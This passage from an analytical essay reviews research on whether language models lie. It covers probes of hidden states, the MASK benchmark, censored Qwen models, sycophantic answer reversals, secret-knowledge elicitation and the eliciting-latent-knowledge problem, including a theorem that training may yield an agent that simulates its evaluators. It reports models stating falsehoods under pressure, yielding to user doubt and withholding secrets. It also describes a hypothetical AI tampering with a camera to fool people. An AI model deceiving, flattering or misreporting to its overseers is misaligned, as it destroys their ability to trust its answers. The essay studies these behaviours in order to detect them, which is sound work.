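Two of their other results also count against the idea of a model that knows the truth and hides it. Averaging the probe's probabilities with the model's beat the probe alone in four of six cases, so the model's answers contained correct information that the probe had missed. The comparison also favoured the probe, which learned from many labelled examples while the model answered without any. When they fine-tuned GPT2-XL on labelled questions, its answers beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, and scored only 1.7 lower on BoolQ.

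How the Canberra model is classified depends on its confidence. If it gave Sydney a 52% probability under the bad wordings and the probe was confident, the case would count as heterogeneity, but at 95% it would count as "deception". In both cases, only the wording would have changed.

### Answering questions that have no answer

The gap is much wider for a newer model on a different task. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was tested on 3,369 questions, just under a third of which had no knowable answer, for example because they called for predictions or were self-contradictory. A linear probe on the model's hidden states distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with 97.4% accuracy, averaged over the two kinds, but the model abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable ones.

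The model also abstained on about 27% of the *answerable* questions, so its refusals had almost nothing to do with whether a question had an answer. This suggests that the model doesn't use the information when it decides whether to answer, even though its behaviour looks like bluffing. It's also possible that the probe detects a type of question, such as a prediction, and that the model doesn't represent whether anyone could answer it.

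If the model did believe that a question had no answer and gave one anyway, it would be dishonest by the formula in *Truthful AI*, because it would be stating something it didn't believe. But it wouldn't be lying in the traditional sense, which requires believing that the statement is false.

### Falsehoods to order and under pressure

Researchers have better evidence that a model has the right answer when they give the model a reason to say something else. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan." They used one prompt that instructed the model to be honest, one that was neutral, and one in which they told the model that it was a dishonest assistant and must judge the statement incorrectly. On simple positive statements, the dishonest prompt cut Llama-3.1-8B's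 accuracy from 97% to 10% and Gemma-2-9B's from 98% to 16%. Mistral-7B mostly did not follow the instruction, and its accuracy stayed at 92%.

Linear probes could predict the models' answers under all three prompts. Long and colleagues conclude that the factual information survives and that later layers swap the answer. That goes beyond their evidence, because they trained a separate probe for each prompt to predict the model's answer, not whether the statement was true. When a model reverses nearly every answer, true statements almost always get the answer "False", so a probe could succeed by detecting either the truth or the coming answer. A late swap also fits poorly with their comparison of the models' internal features, which in Llama differed most between the honest and dishonest prompts around layers 10 to 16 of 32. Mallen and colleagues' experiment with "Bob" is better evidence that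 factual information can survive, since they trained their probes on truthful answers.

A model that states a falsehood on request isn't lying to the person who asked for it, whatever its hidden states contain, much as an actor isn't lying when speaking a line.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) designed *The MASK Benchmark* to create situations where a false answer would mislead someone. It contains about 1,500 examples, each with a neutral question and a "pressure prompt", such as a request for a press statement that would read better with a false figure. They asked the model the neutral question three times, and for yes-or-no matters they added two related questions. Consistent answers count as the model's belief, and an answer under pressure that contradicts this belief counts as a lie. A separate accuracy score compares the belief with the facts.

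In ten leading models of early 2025, the share of lies ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). This is good evidence that more accurate models aren't necessarily more honest, and that a benchmark of factual questions doesn't measure honesty. After removing the pressure, the researchers asked GPT-4o whether it had lied. Its answers matched the benchmark's labels 83.6% of the time.

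The weak point is intent, which Ren and colleagues build into the scenarios but don't check. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) suspect that models often treat these scenarios as fiction. In one, the model plays a secret service agent and the president asks whether some documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely said they were, but it surrounded the dialogue with stage directions about its posture and gaze. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The scenario comes from a group of MASK prompts that, according to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), supply the relevant facts, so there is no neutral question about what the model believes. A low MASK score may therefore partly reflect role-playing.

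MASK would not classify the Canberra model as lying. If the model answered "Sydney" to any of the neutral questions, it would have no consistent belief about the capital, and none of its answers could count as a lie.

### Changing one thing at a time

These cases suggest a working test, which is to change one thing about a question the model answers correctly and see whether the answer flips. If harmless rewording flips it, the model most likely failed to retrieve information it has. If the answer flips with changes in who is asking, what the model stands to gain, or how sensitive the topic is, the model is more likely to be *misreporting*, meaning that it gives an answer other than the one it would otherwise stand by. A probe of the hidden states provides a second result to compare with each answer.

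| What changes | The decoded answer stays correct | The decoded answer changes too |
|---|---|---|
| Only the wording | Failed access | Failed recall |
| The audience, the incentive or the topic | Misreporting | A new belief, or a role that the model is playing |

Misreporting may be a habit, so it isn't enough to show that a model is lying. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who plainly doesn't believe it, it has probably just learned that whining opens doors. One can test whether a model intends to mislead by changing what its audience already knows, since a model with that intent has less reason to say something false to a reader who knows the truth.

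The Canberra model's three errors look like failed access, because they follow long, chatty wordings and nobody gains from them. But one of those wordings, "I'm visiting Australia's capital, so which city am I going to?", also tells the model that the user is a tourist. To separate the effect of the wording from that of the user's identity, one could have a tourist ask the short question and a geography teacher ask a long one. If the model answered only the tourist wrongly, the case for misreporting would be stronger, though the model might just have misunderstood the question.

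*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) challenges the assumption that harmless prompts produce only harmless errors. It defines deception as an intention plus a behaviour, and looks for both without putting the model under pressure. The models had to say whether one person could reach another through a chain of contacts. The paper treats errors that lean one way as a sign of hidden intention, for example when a model does worse on broken chains than on complete ones. By that standard, the Canberra model is suspicious too, since all its errors favour Sydney. But we would expect the same pattern if the model simply associated Australia more strongly with Sydney than with Canberra. As Shkolnikov argues, a preference for a false answer isn't evidence of deceit until something links it to the advantage of misleading.

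### Models that censor political topics

It helps if a real case comes from a model that nobody built for the experiment. Researchers often test lie detectors on models they have trained to lie, but such models may not hold the beliefs they are supposedly lying about. Smith and colleagues raised this worry, and Cooney found further evidence for it.

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied Chinese models trained to censor subjects such as Falun Gong and the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. They picked 90 questions that Qwen3-32B tended to answer badly, then took over 1,500 relevant facts from an uncensored model's answers and checked them with another model. Two Qwen3 models often refused to answer or stated falsehoods, but occasionally they answered correctly.

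A topic is the weakest of the three signals in the test, because a model may also do badly on a topic it knows little about. Lack of knowledge largely fails to explain the poor answers here. Across ten answers per question, the smaller model gave 26% of the facts before the researchers trained it to be honest about unrelated matters, and 73% afterward. The training contained nothing about the censored topics, so the facts must already have been in the model.

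The models could also classify their own answers as true or false almost as well as an uncensored model could, when Casademunt and colleagues presented the answers as another model's. Linear probes trained on unrelated statements did about as well as this self-classification in the smaller model, but less well in the larger one. The decoded answer and the model's own classification therefore both contradicted its original answer, which puts these falsehoods in the table's misreporting cell.

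The Qwen models' false answers about Tiananmen are harder to call lies. Filling the prompt with unrelated conversations made the models more truthful, even when the conversations had nothing to do with honesty, and so did further training on ordinary chat. These changes should be less likely to remove a plan to mislead readers than a habit tied to the usual format of a question. The developers may be the ones who intend to mislead. *Truthful AI* describes a spokesperson who believes what she tells the public, while her colleagues know it's false. The company has lied even if she hasn't. Unlike her, the Qwen models evidently have the facts, but their false answers also serve someone else's purpose.

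### When the pressure changes the hidden state

The test works best when the decoded answer stays the same, but sometimes it changes. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to separate factual from non-factual answers in Gemma 3 27B. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and added two examples of reversed answers. After that, the probe scored false answers as more factual than true ones, and the model's accuracy on general questions fell from 99% to 12%. Anyone looking for a divergence between the probe and the model would have found them agreeing on falsehoods.

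Lampinen and colleagues retrained the probe with opposite-day prompts included, so that it no longer depended on which answer the model was about to give. Its classifications still reversed on some questions after a conversation in which the model had described the spiritual power of chakras and called itself a god. Accuracy fell from 78% to zero on questions about chakras, but only to 95% on general questions. Stories with similarly strange content had much less effect. When the model played both sides of a debate about whether it was conscious, the probe's classifications changed with the speaker. The researchers take this to mean that the hidden states change with the role the model is playing, and that its beliefs haven't really changed.

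We can't tell from hidden states alone whether a model is playing a role or has a new belief, but asking it to step out of the role may help. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini to stop role-playing after a MASK prompt, it almost always went back to describing itself as Gemini. But when they told it at the start that it was Qwen, a rival model, it was very hard to persuade otherwise. They conclude that the Qwen prompt had probably changed what the model believed about itself, in which case its false answers were honest.

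A user's doubt is partly pressure and partly evidence. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) replied to models' answers with mild remarks such as "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" Gemma-3-4B then changed 41% of its correct answers to wrong ones, and Llama 3.2 3B changed 52%. Because the models were responding to the user's attitude, the test suggests misreporting. But a person who hears such a remark may reasonably become less sure, and a stronger hint, such as a professor's opinion, might erase the right answer from the hidden states. The direction in the hidden states that predicted these reversals had little in common with known directions for truth. Yielding to doubt may therefore be a separate process from losing the right answer, but this doesn't show whether the right answer could still be decoded after the model yielded.

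The test can also misclassify a trained habit whose trigger looks innocent. If someone trained a model to say "Sydney" whenever a message contained the word "visiting", its errors would depend on the wording and look like failed access, even though they were trained in deliberately. And if a model gave every audience the same false answer however the question was worded, its answer would never change, so only a probe or someone who already knew the correct answer could reveal the error.

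## What the disagreement shows about eliciting latent knowledge

When nobody knows the correct answer to a question, someone has to decide whether to trust the probe. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, where they asked how to train a model to report the information it has about the world, including information its trainers can't check.

Their example is a vault that holds a diamond. An AI system controls the vault's equipment. It uses a prediction model to forecast what a camera will show after each of many possible sequences of actions, then carries out a sequence whose forecast looks good to people. Some sequences might tamper with the camera or replace the diamond with a fake, so that the video looks fine although the diamond is gone. The model can only predict that video correctly if it takes the tampering into account, so its hidden states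 should carry information about the tampering, even though its output is only a video of a diamond.

Christiano and colleagues therefore add a *reporter*, a second output that uses the prediction model's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" A probe is a very simple reporter. People can train the reporter only on cases they understand, and at least two reporters would fit those cases perfectly. The *direct translator* converts the model's representation of the situation into human terms. For example, if the model tracks what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's location and checks whether it is inside the vault. The *human simulator* answers with what a person would conclude from the video and the actions. If people mislabel some training cases, the human simulator fits better than the direct translator because it copies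 their mistakes.

### Two reporters and ten wordings

Suppose that in each of three situations, someone asks about the diamond in ten wordings, from "Is the diamond still in the vault?" to "I'm about to lock up, so is the diamond where it should be?"

| Situation | Camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | A diamond | Yes, 10 times | Yes, 10 times |
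| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No, 10 times | No, 10 times |
| A thief takes it and plays old footage to the camera | A diamond | No, 10 times | Yes, 10 times |

Neither reporter ever changes its answer when the question is reworded. They differ only in the third situation, where the camera would fool a person. More wordings wouldn't change that, because rewording the question doesn't change the vault, the video or what a person would conclude from the video.

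In principle, state safety separates the translator from the simulator. The correct answer in the third situation is "no", so the translator passes and the simulator fails. But only someone who knows that the diamond is gone can score the test this way. An evaluator who trusts the camera would take "yes" as correct, pass the simulator and fail the translator. Testers who don't know the truth can measure how steady an answer is, but not whether it is right.

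A steady probe can still show that there is something to extract. If a fixed probe stays accurate on new questions and new wordings, and control experiments show that it isn't computing the answers itself, the hidden states contain information that survives rewording, which an honest reporter needs. In the vault example, though, that information might only be that the camera will show a diamond, which the hidden states could represent just as steadily as the fact that the diamond is gone.

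Known misconceptions can help tell the reporters apart. Many people think Sydney is the capital of Australia, so a probe that decodes popular opinion should favour Sydney. Christiano and colleagues considered a similar idea, in which a trusted person would operate the vault, deliberately fool the people watching, and then label what really happened. A reporter that imitates an ordinary observer would get these cases wrong.

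But a reporter could instead imitate a more thorough observer. If a person could find a hundred flaws in the camera's software, this reporter would check for all of them and catch every trick the operator might have thought of. It would still miss an attack that relied on a fact about transistors that no person understands. AI assistants could teach people more of what the model has learned, but training might find such facts with less computation than the assistants need to explain them. In the worst case, the model's picture of the world might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond", so people wouldn't know how to translate it. Christiano and colleagues reject a proposal as soon as they can describe one plausible case that defeats it, so their arguments show that these methods could fail, but not how often they would.

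### Contrast-consistent search

The best-known early attempt to read a model's knowledge without human labels is *contrast-consistent search*, from Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. It relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a clear question. For each question, they made one text ending in "Yes" and another ending in "No", and recorded the hidden state for each. They subtracted the average "Yes" state from the first and the average "No" state from the second, so that the probe wouldn't just detect the last word. They then fitted a linear probe that gives the probabilities $p_i^+$ and $p_i^-$ that the two texts are true, by minimising this loss over $n$ questions:

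$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big( \big[p_i^+ - (1 - p_i^-)\big]^2 + \min\{p_i^+, p_i^-\}^2 \Big)$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when at least one of them is close to 0, which stops the probe from giving 0.5 to every answer. If the probe gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it gives both 0.5, the loss is 0.25.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, Burns and colleagues' probe was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, after a correction for favouring one answer, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. The standard deviation of accuracy across prompts was 3.2 points for Burns and colleagues' probe and 6.1 for the answers. This suggests that hidden states are steadier than answers but doesn't establish it, because flips on individual questions can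 cancel out in overall accuracy. State safety also requires the same readout for every wording, and theirs varied slightly because they subtracted separate averages for each prompt format.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss can't pick out knowledge. Take any property of questions that is either present or absent, and let $h(q_i)$ be 1 if question $q_i$ has it and 0 if not. Now define a probe by

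$$p_i^+ = h(q_i), \qquad p_i^- = 1 - h(q_i)$$

The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero for any property. Both reporters in the vault are therefore consistent and confident and have zero loss, even though the translator gives "yes" a probability of 0 when the thief plays old footage and the simulator gives it a probability of 1.

The proof shows that such probes exist, but they may not be linear, and training may not find them. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding a randomly chosen opinion to film reviews, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The prompt said that Alice was an expert whose answers everyone copied. In Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, contrast-consistent search then predicted Alice's opinion but did badly at predicting whether the review was positive.

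They point out that the probe may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one at the end of the text. That explanation doesn't fit another of their experiments, in which Alice gave wrong answers about companies in the worked examples but expressed no opinion on the final text. The probes in that experiment differed only in their random starting values, yet almost half of them gave the wrong answer Alice would have given when the final text was about a company. Two other methods that don't use labels mostly gave the correct topic.

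A probe trained on correct labels worked well in all these experiments, but people don't have correct labels in the vault case. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) traces the weakness of contrast-consistent search to its subtraction step, which removes the most prominent difference between the two texts. The method assumes that the next most prominent difference is knowledge, which may not be true. Farquhar and colleagues expect further consistency requirements to have the same problem, because another person's beliefs can be consistent too. Steadiness under rewording is one such requirement, and a probe that tracks Alice's opinion of a film could meet it, because her opinion doesn't depend on how someone asks about it.

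### Quirky models

In 2023, Mallen and colleagues took a more practical approach and measured how well probes work when researchers know the truth. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 datasets to make 96 "quirky" models, which follow a mistaken rule whenever the prompt mentions Bob. In one dataset, Bob's rule is that a region's capital is its largest city, the same kind of mistake as answering "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia.

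The researchers trained probes on prompts that mention Alice, which the models answer correctly, and tested them on Bob's. They scored each probe by the share of a gap that it closed:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{AUC} - \text{AUC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{floor}}}$$

The ceiling comes from a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts, and the floor from a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap. When the researchers trained it only on Alice's easiest questions and tested it on Bob's hardest, it still recovered 75%, with an AUC of 0.79 between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. (The capitals dataset contributes little, because the models hardly learned Bob's rule, which left almost no gap to recover.)

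These results can't show whether the probe is a direct translator or a human simulator. The researchers knew the answers to all the questions, so a probe that decoded what a well-informed person would say would get the same score. The hard questions only stood in for questions that nobody can check.

Prompt wording affected the results more than the main figures show. When Mallen and colleagues replaced their single prompt format for Mistral 7B with a mixture of at least ten, which varied in style and sentence structure, the share of the gap that contrast-consistent search recovered fell from 67% to −1%. The average across methods fell from 63% to 41%. The model's own answers did not get significantly worse, so this is the opposite of the Canberra pattern. The drop depended on the readout method, since a simple supervised probe at the last token of the prompt did slightly better with the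 mixture (70% instead of 63%).

Another approach is to detect when an answer may be untrustworthy, without trying to extract the right one. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge") aims to distinguish cases where the model predicts that the diamond will stay from cases where it predicts that someone will tamper with the camera. Mallen and colleagues tried a version of this by recording the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then flagging any question whose pattern of outputs was far from normal. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUC of up to 0.95. The detector could have relied only on the name "Bob", but it did worse on the datasets where the model's answers hardly differed between Alice and Bob, so it probably detected more than the name. This method can flag a suspect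 answer but can't supply the right one, and a harmless but unusual case could also be flagged.

### Secrets and supplied answers

All of that work used models that are small or old by current standards. More recent studies try to extract information from models that withhold it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One gave hints about a secret word, another followed instructions hidden in an encoded string, and the third tailored its advice to the user's gender. A smaller model then had to guess the secret, with or without help from extraction methods.

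The most effective methods used only text. When the researchers wrote the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue, the smaller model succeeded more than 90% of the time for the hidden instructions and the user's gender. Guessing the gender would succeed half the time, since there were only two options. Methods that read hidden states also helped in those two cases, but less. Almost no method worked well for the secret word.

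Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without retrieving the secret, and its hidden states then contain little information about it. Reading hidden states worked better on ordinary requests that required the model to use the secret. So the model may still have the information even if a probe detects nothing in one run.

They also corrected an earlier draft, in which methods based on hidden states had looked unrealistically good at finding the secret word. The training data had contained too little unrelated conversation, so the models' hidden states were always biased towards the secret. The censored Chinese models studied by Casademunt and colleagues avoid that risk, because nobody planted their secrets for an experiment.

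*MechELK* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that finds knowledge in the hidden states and then makes the model output it. The method looks for features that are more active when the question is followed by the correct answer than by a wrong one, and keeps those that make the correct answer more likely when strengthened. It then pushes the hidden state in the direction of those features. The paper reports an average accuracy of 84.7%, against 78.5% for contrast-consistent search, but the scores in its main results average 83.4% and 74.0%.

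The more serious problem is that the method needs the correct answer as an input. It searches for a way to make the model give an answer the researchers already know, but in the vault nobody would know which answer to supply. A good control would be to supply "Sydney" as the correct answer and see whether the method elicits it just as easily.

Their definition of latent knowledge is also too broad. A model that answers a question wrongly still has latent knowledge of the answer if some linear function of the hidden states at some layer scores the correct answer above the others. The function can differ for each question. With four candidate answers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, such a function almost always exists, whichever answer one calls correct, so a model would have latent knowledge of nearly everything it gets wrong.

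Park and colleagues also tested rewording, with 50 sets of five equivalent questions. The directions their method found for different wordings had an average cosine similarity of 0.89, where 1 means the same direction. But the researchers supplied the same correct answer for every wording in a set, so the directions may be similar only because they all make the same words more likely.

### The impossibility theorem

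*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, from June 2026, turns the worry about two reporters into a theorem. It calls the human simulator an *evaluation simulator*, because the feedback need not come from a person. It considers an agent that answers questions, and calls the agent *robustly capable* in a set of situations if it earns the highest possible expected reward in each of them. An honest agent gives the answer that it considers most probable. The main assumptions are:

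1. In training, the agent earns a reward when its answer matches the evaluator's best guess.
2. The evaluator makes no mistakes in the training situations but does make one in some other situation.
3. The training method is *indifferent* between agents that are robustly capable in training, which means that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them.

It follows that training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof compares two goals. Let $D$ be the agent's answer, $E$ the evaluator's and $Y$ the correct one (more exactly, the most probable one given what the agent observes):

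$$U = 1 \text{ if } D = Y, \text{ otherwise } 0 \qquad\qquad \tilde{U} = 1 \text{ if } D = E, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

In training, the evaluator is always right, so $E = Y$ and the same answers are best for both goals. An agent that pursues $\tilde{U}$ perfectly in every situation and has an accurate picture of the world earns the highest possible reward in training, so by the third assumption the training method may produce it. In the situation where the evaluator is wrong, this agent gives the evaluator's answer even though it considers another answer more probable, so it is dishonest. In the vault example, the first two situations would be used for training, and the stolen diamond with old footage would be the new situation.

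A companion theorem shows that if evaluators make mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. For instance, if evaluators are always fooled by old footage, only an agent that says the missing diamond is safe can earn the full reward.

The theorems assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which rules out an agent with no concept of a diamond. So the result holds even for an easier version of the problem that Christiano and colleagues posed.

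The proof depends mainly on the third assumption, that training could produce any agent that does well. It then describes a bad agent that does well. Under this assumption, no training method based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, but the theorem doesn't establish how likely a bad outcome is. The assumption would be false if training reliably favoured translators, perhaps because translating is simpler than simulating a person. Developers would need a reason to believe this other than the agents' behaviour in training, because a translator and a simulator behave identically there.

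The theorem doesn't cover methods that use the model's internals, and the paper suggests using them to provide feedback. But much the same ambiguity arises with a probe. If people label its training examples all correctly, the labels fit "the diamond is in the vault" and "a person would think the diamond is in the vault" equally well. A linear probe is too simple to simulate a person, so it could learn the second only if the model's hidden states already represent what a person would think. The experiments with Alice suggest that some models prominently represent other people's opinions.

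### Testing a model and training one

Assertion safety is a test of an existing model, whereas the theorem is about ways of producing one, so the theorem doesn't imply that models will fail the test or that a model that passes is dishonest. If the evaluators know that Canberra is Australia's capital, an evaluation simulator will answer "Canberra" under all ten wordings, and so will an honest model with the same knowledge. Both are assertion-safe, and users can rely on either for that question.

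If the evaluators would get every question right, passing the test can't show that a model is honest, however many wordings the test includes. On questions the evaluators get wrong, they would also mark the test wrongly, as they would for the reporters in the vault example.

Testers can do better by staging situations where they know the truth but the training evaluators would not. They could remove the diamond, play old footage to the camera, and ask about the diamond in all ten wordings. If the model answered "yes" all ten times, it either failed to detect the trick or reported what an evaluator would think. Ten "no" answers would be evidence that the model isn't simulating those evaluators, but only for tricks like the ones the testers thought of.

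If developers then reward models for passing, the staged situations become part of the training and the theorem applies again. An agent that simulates evaluators who know about old footage would get as much reward as an honest one. Rewarding steadiness alone would be worse, because the Canberra model could get the full reward by answering "Sydney" ten times.
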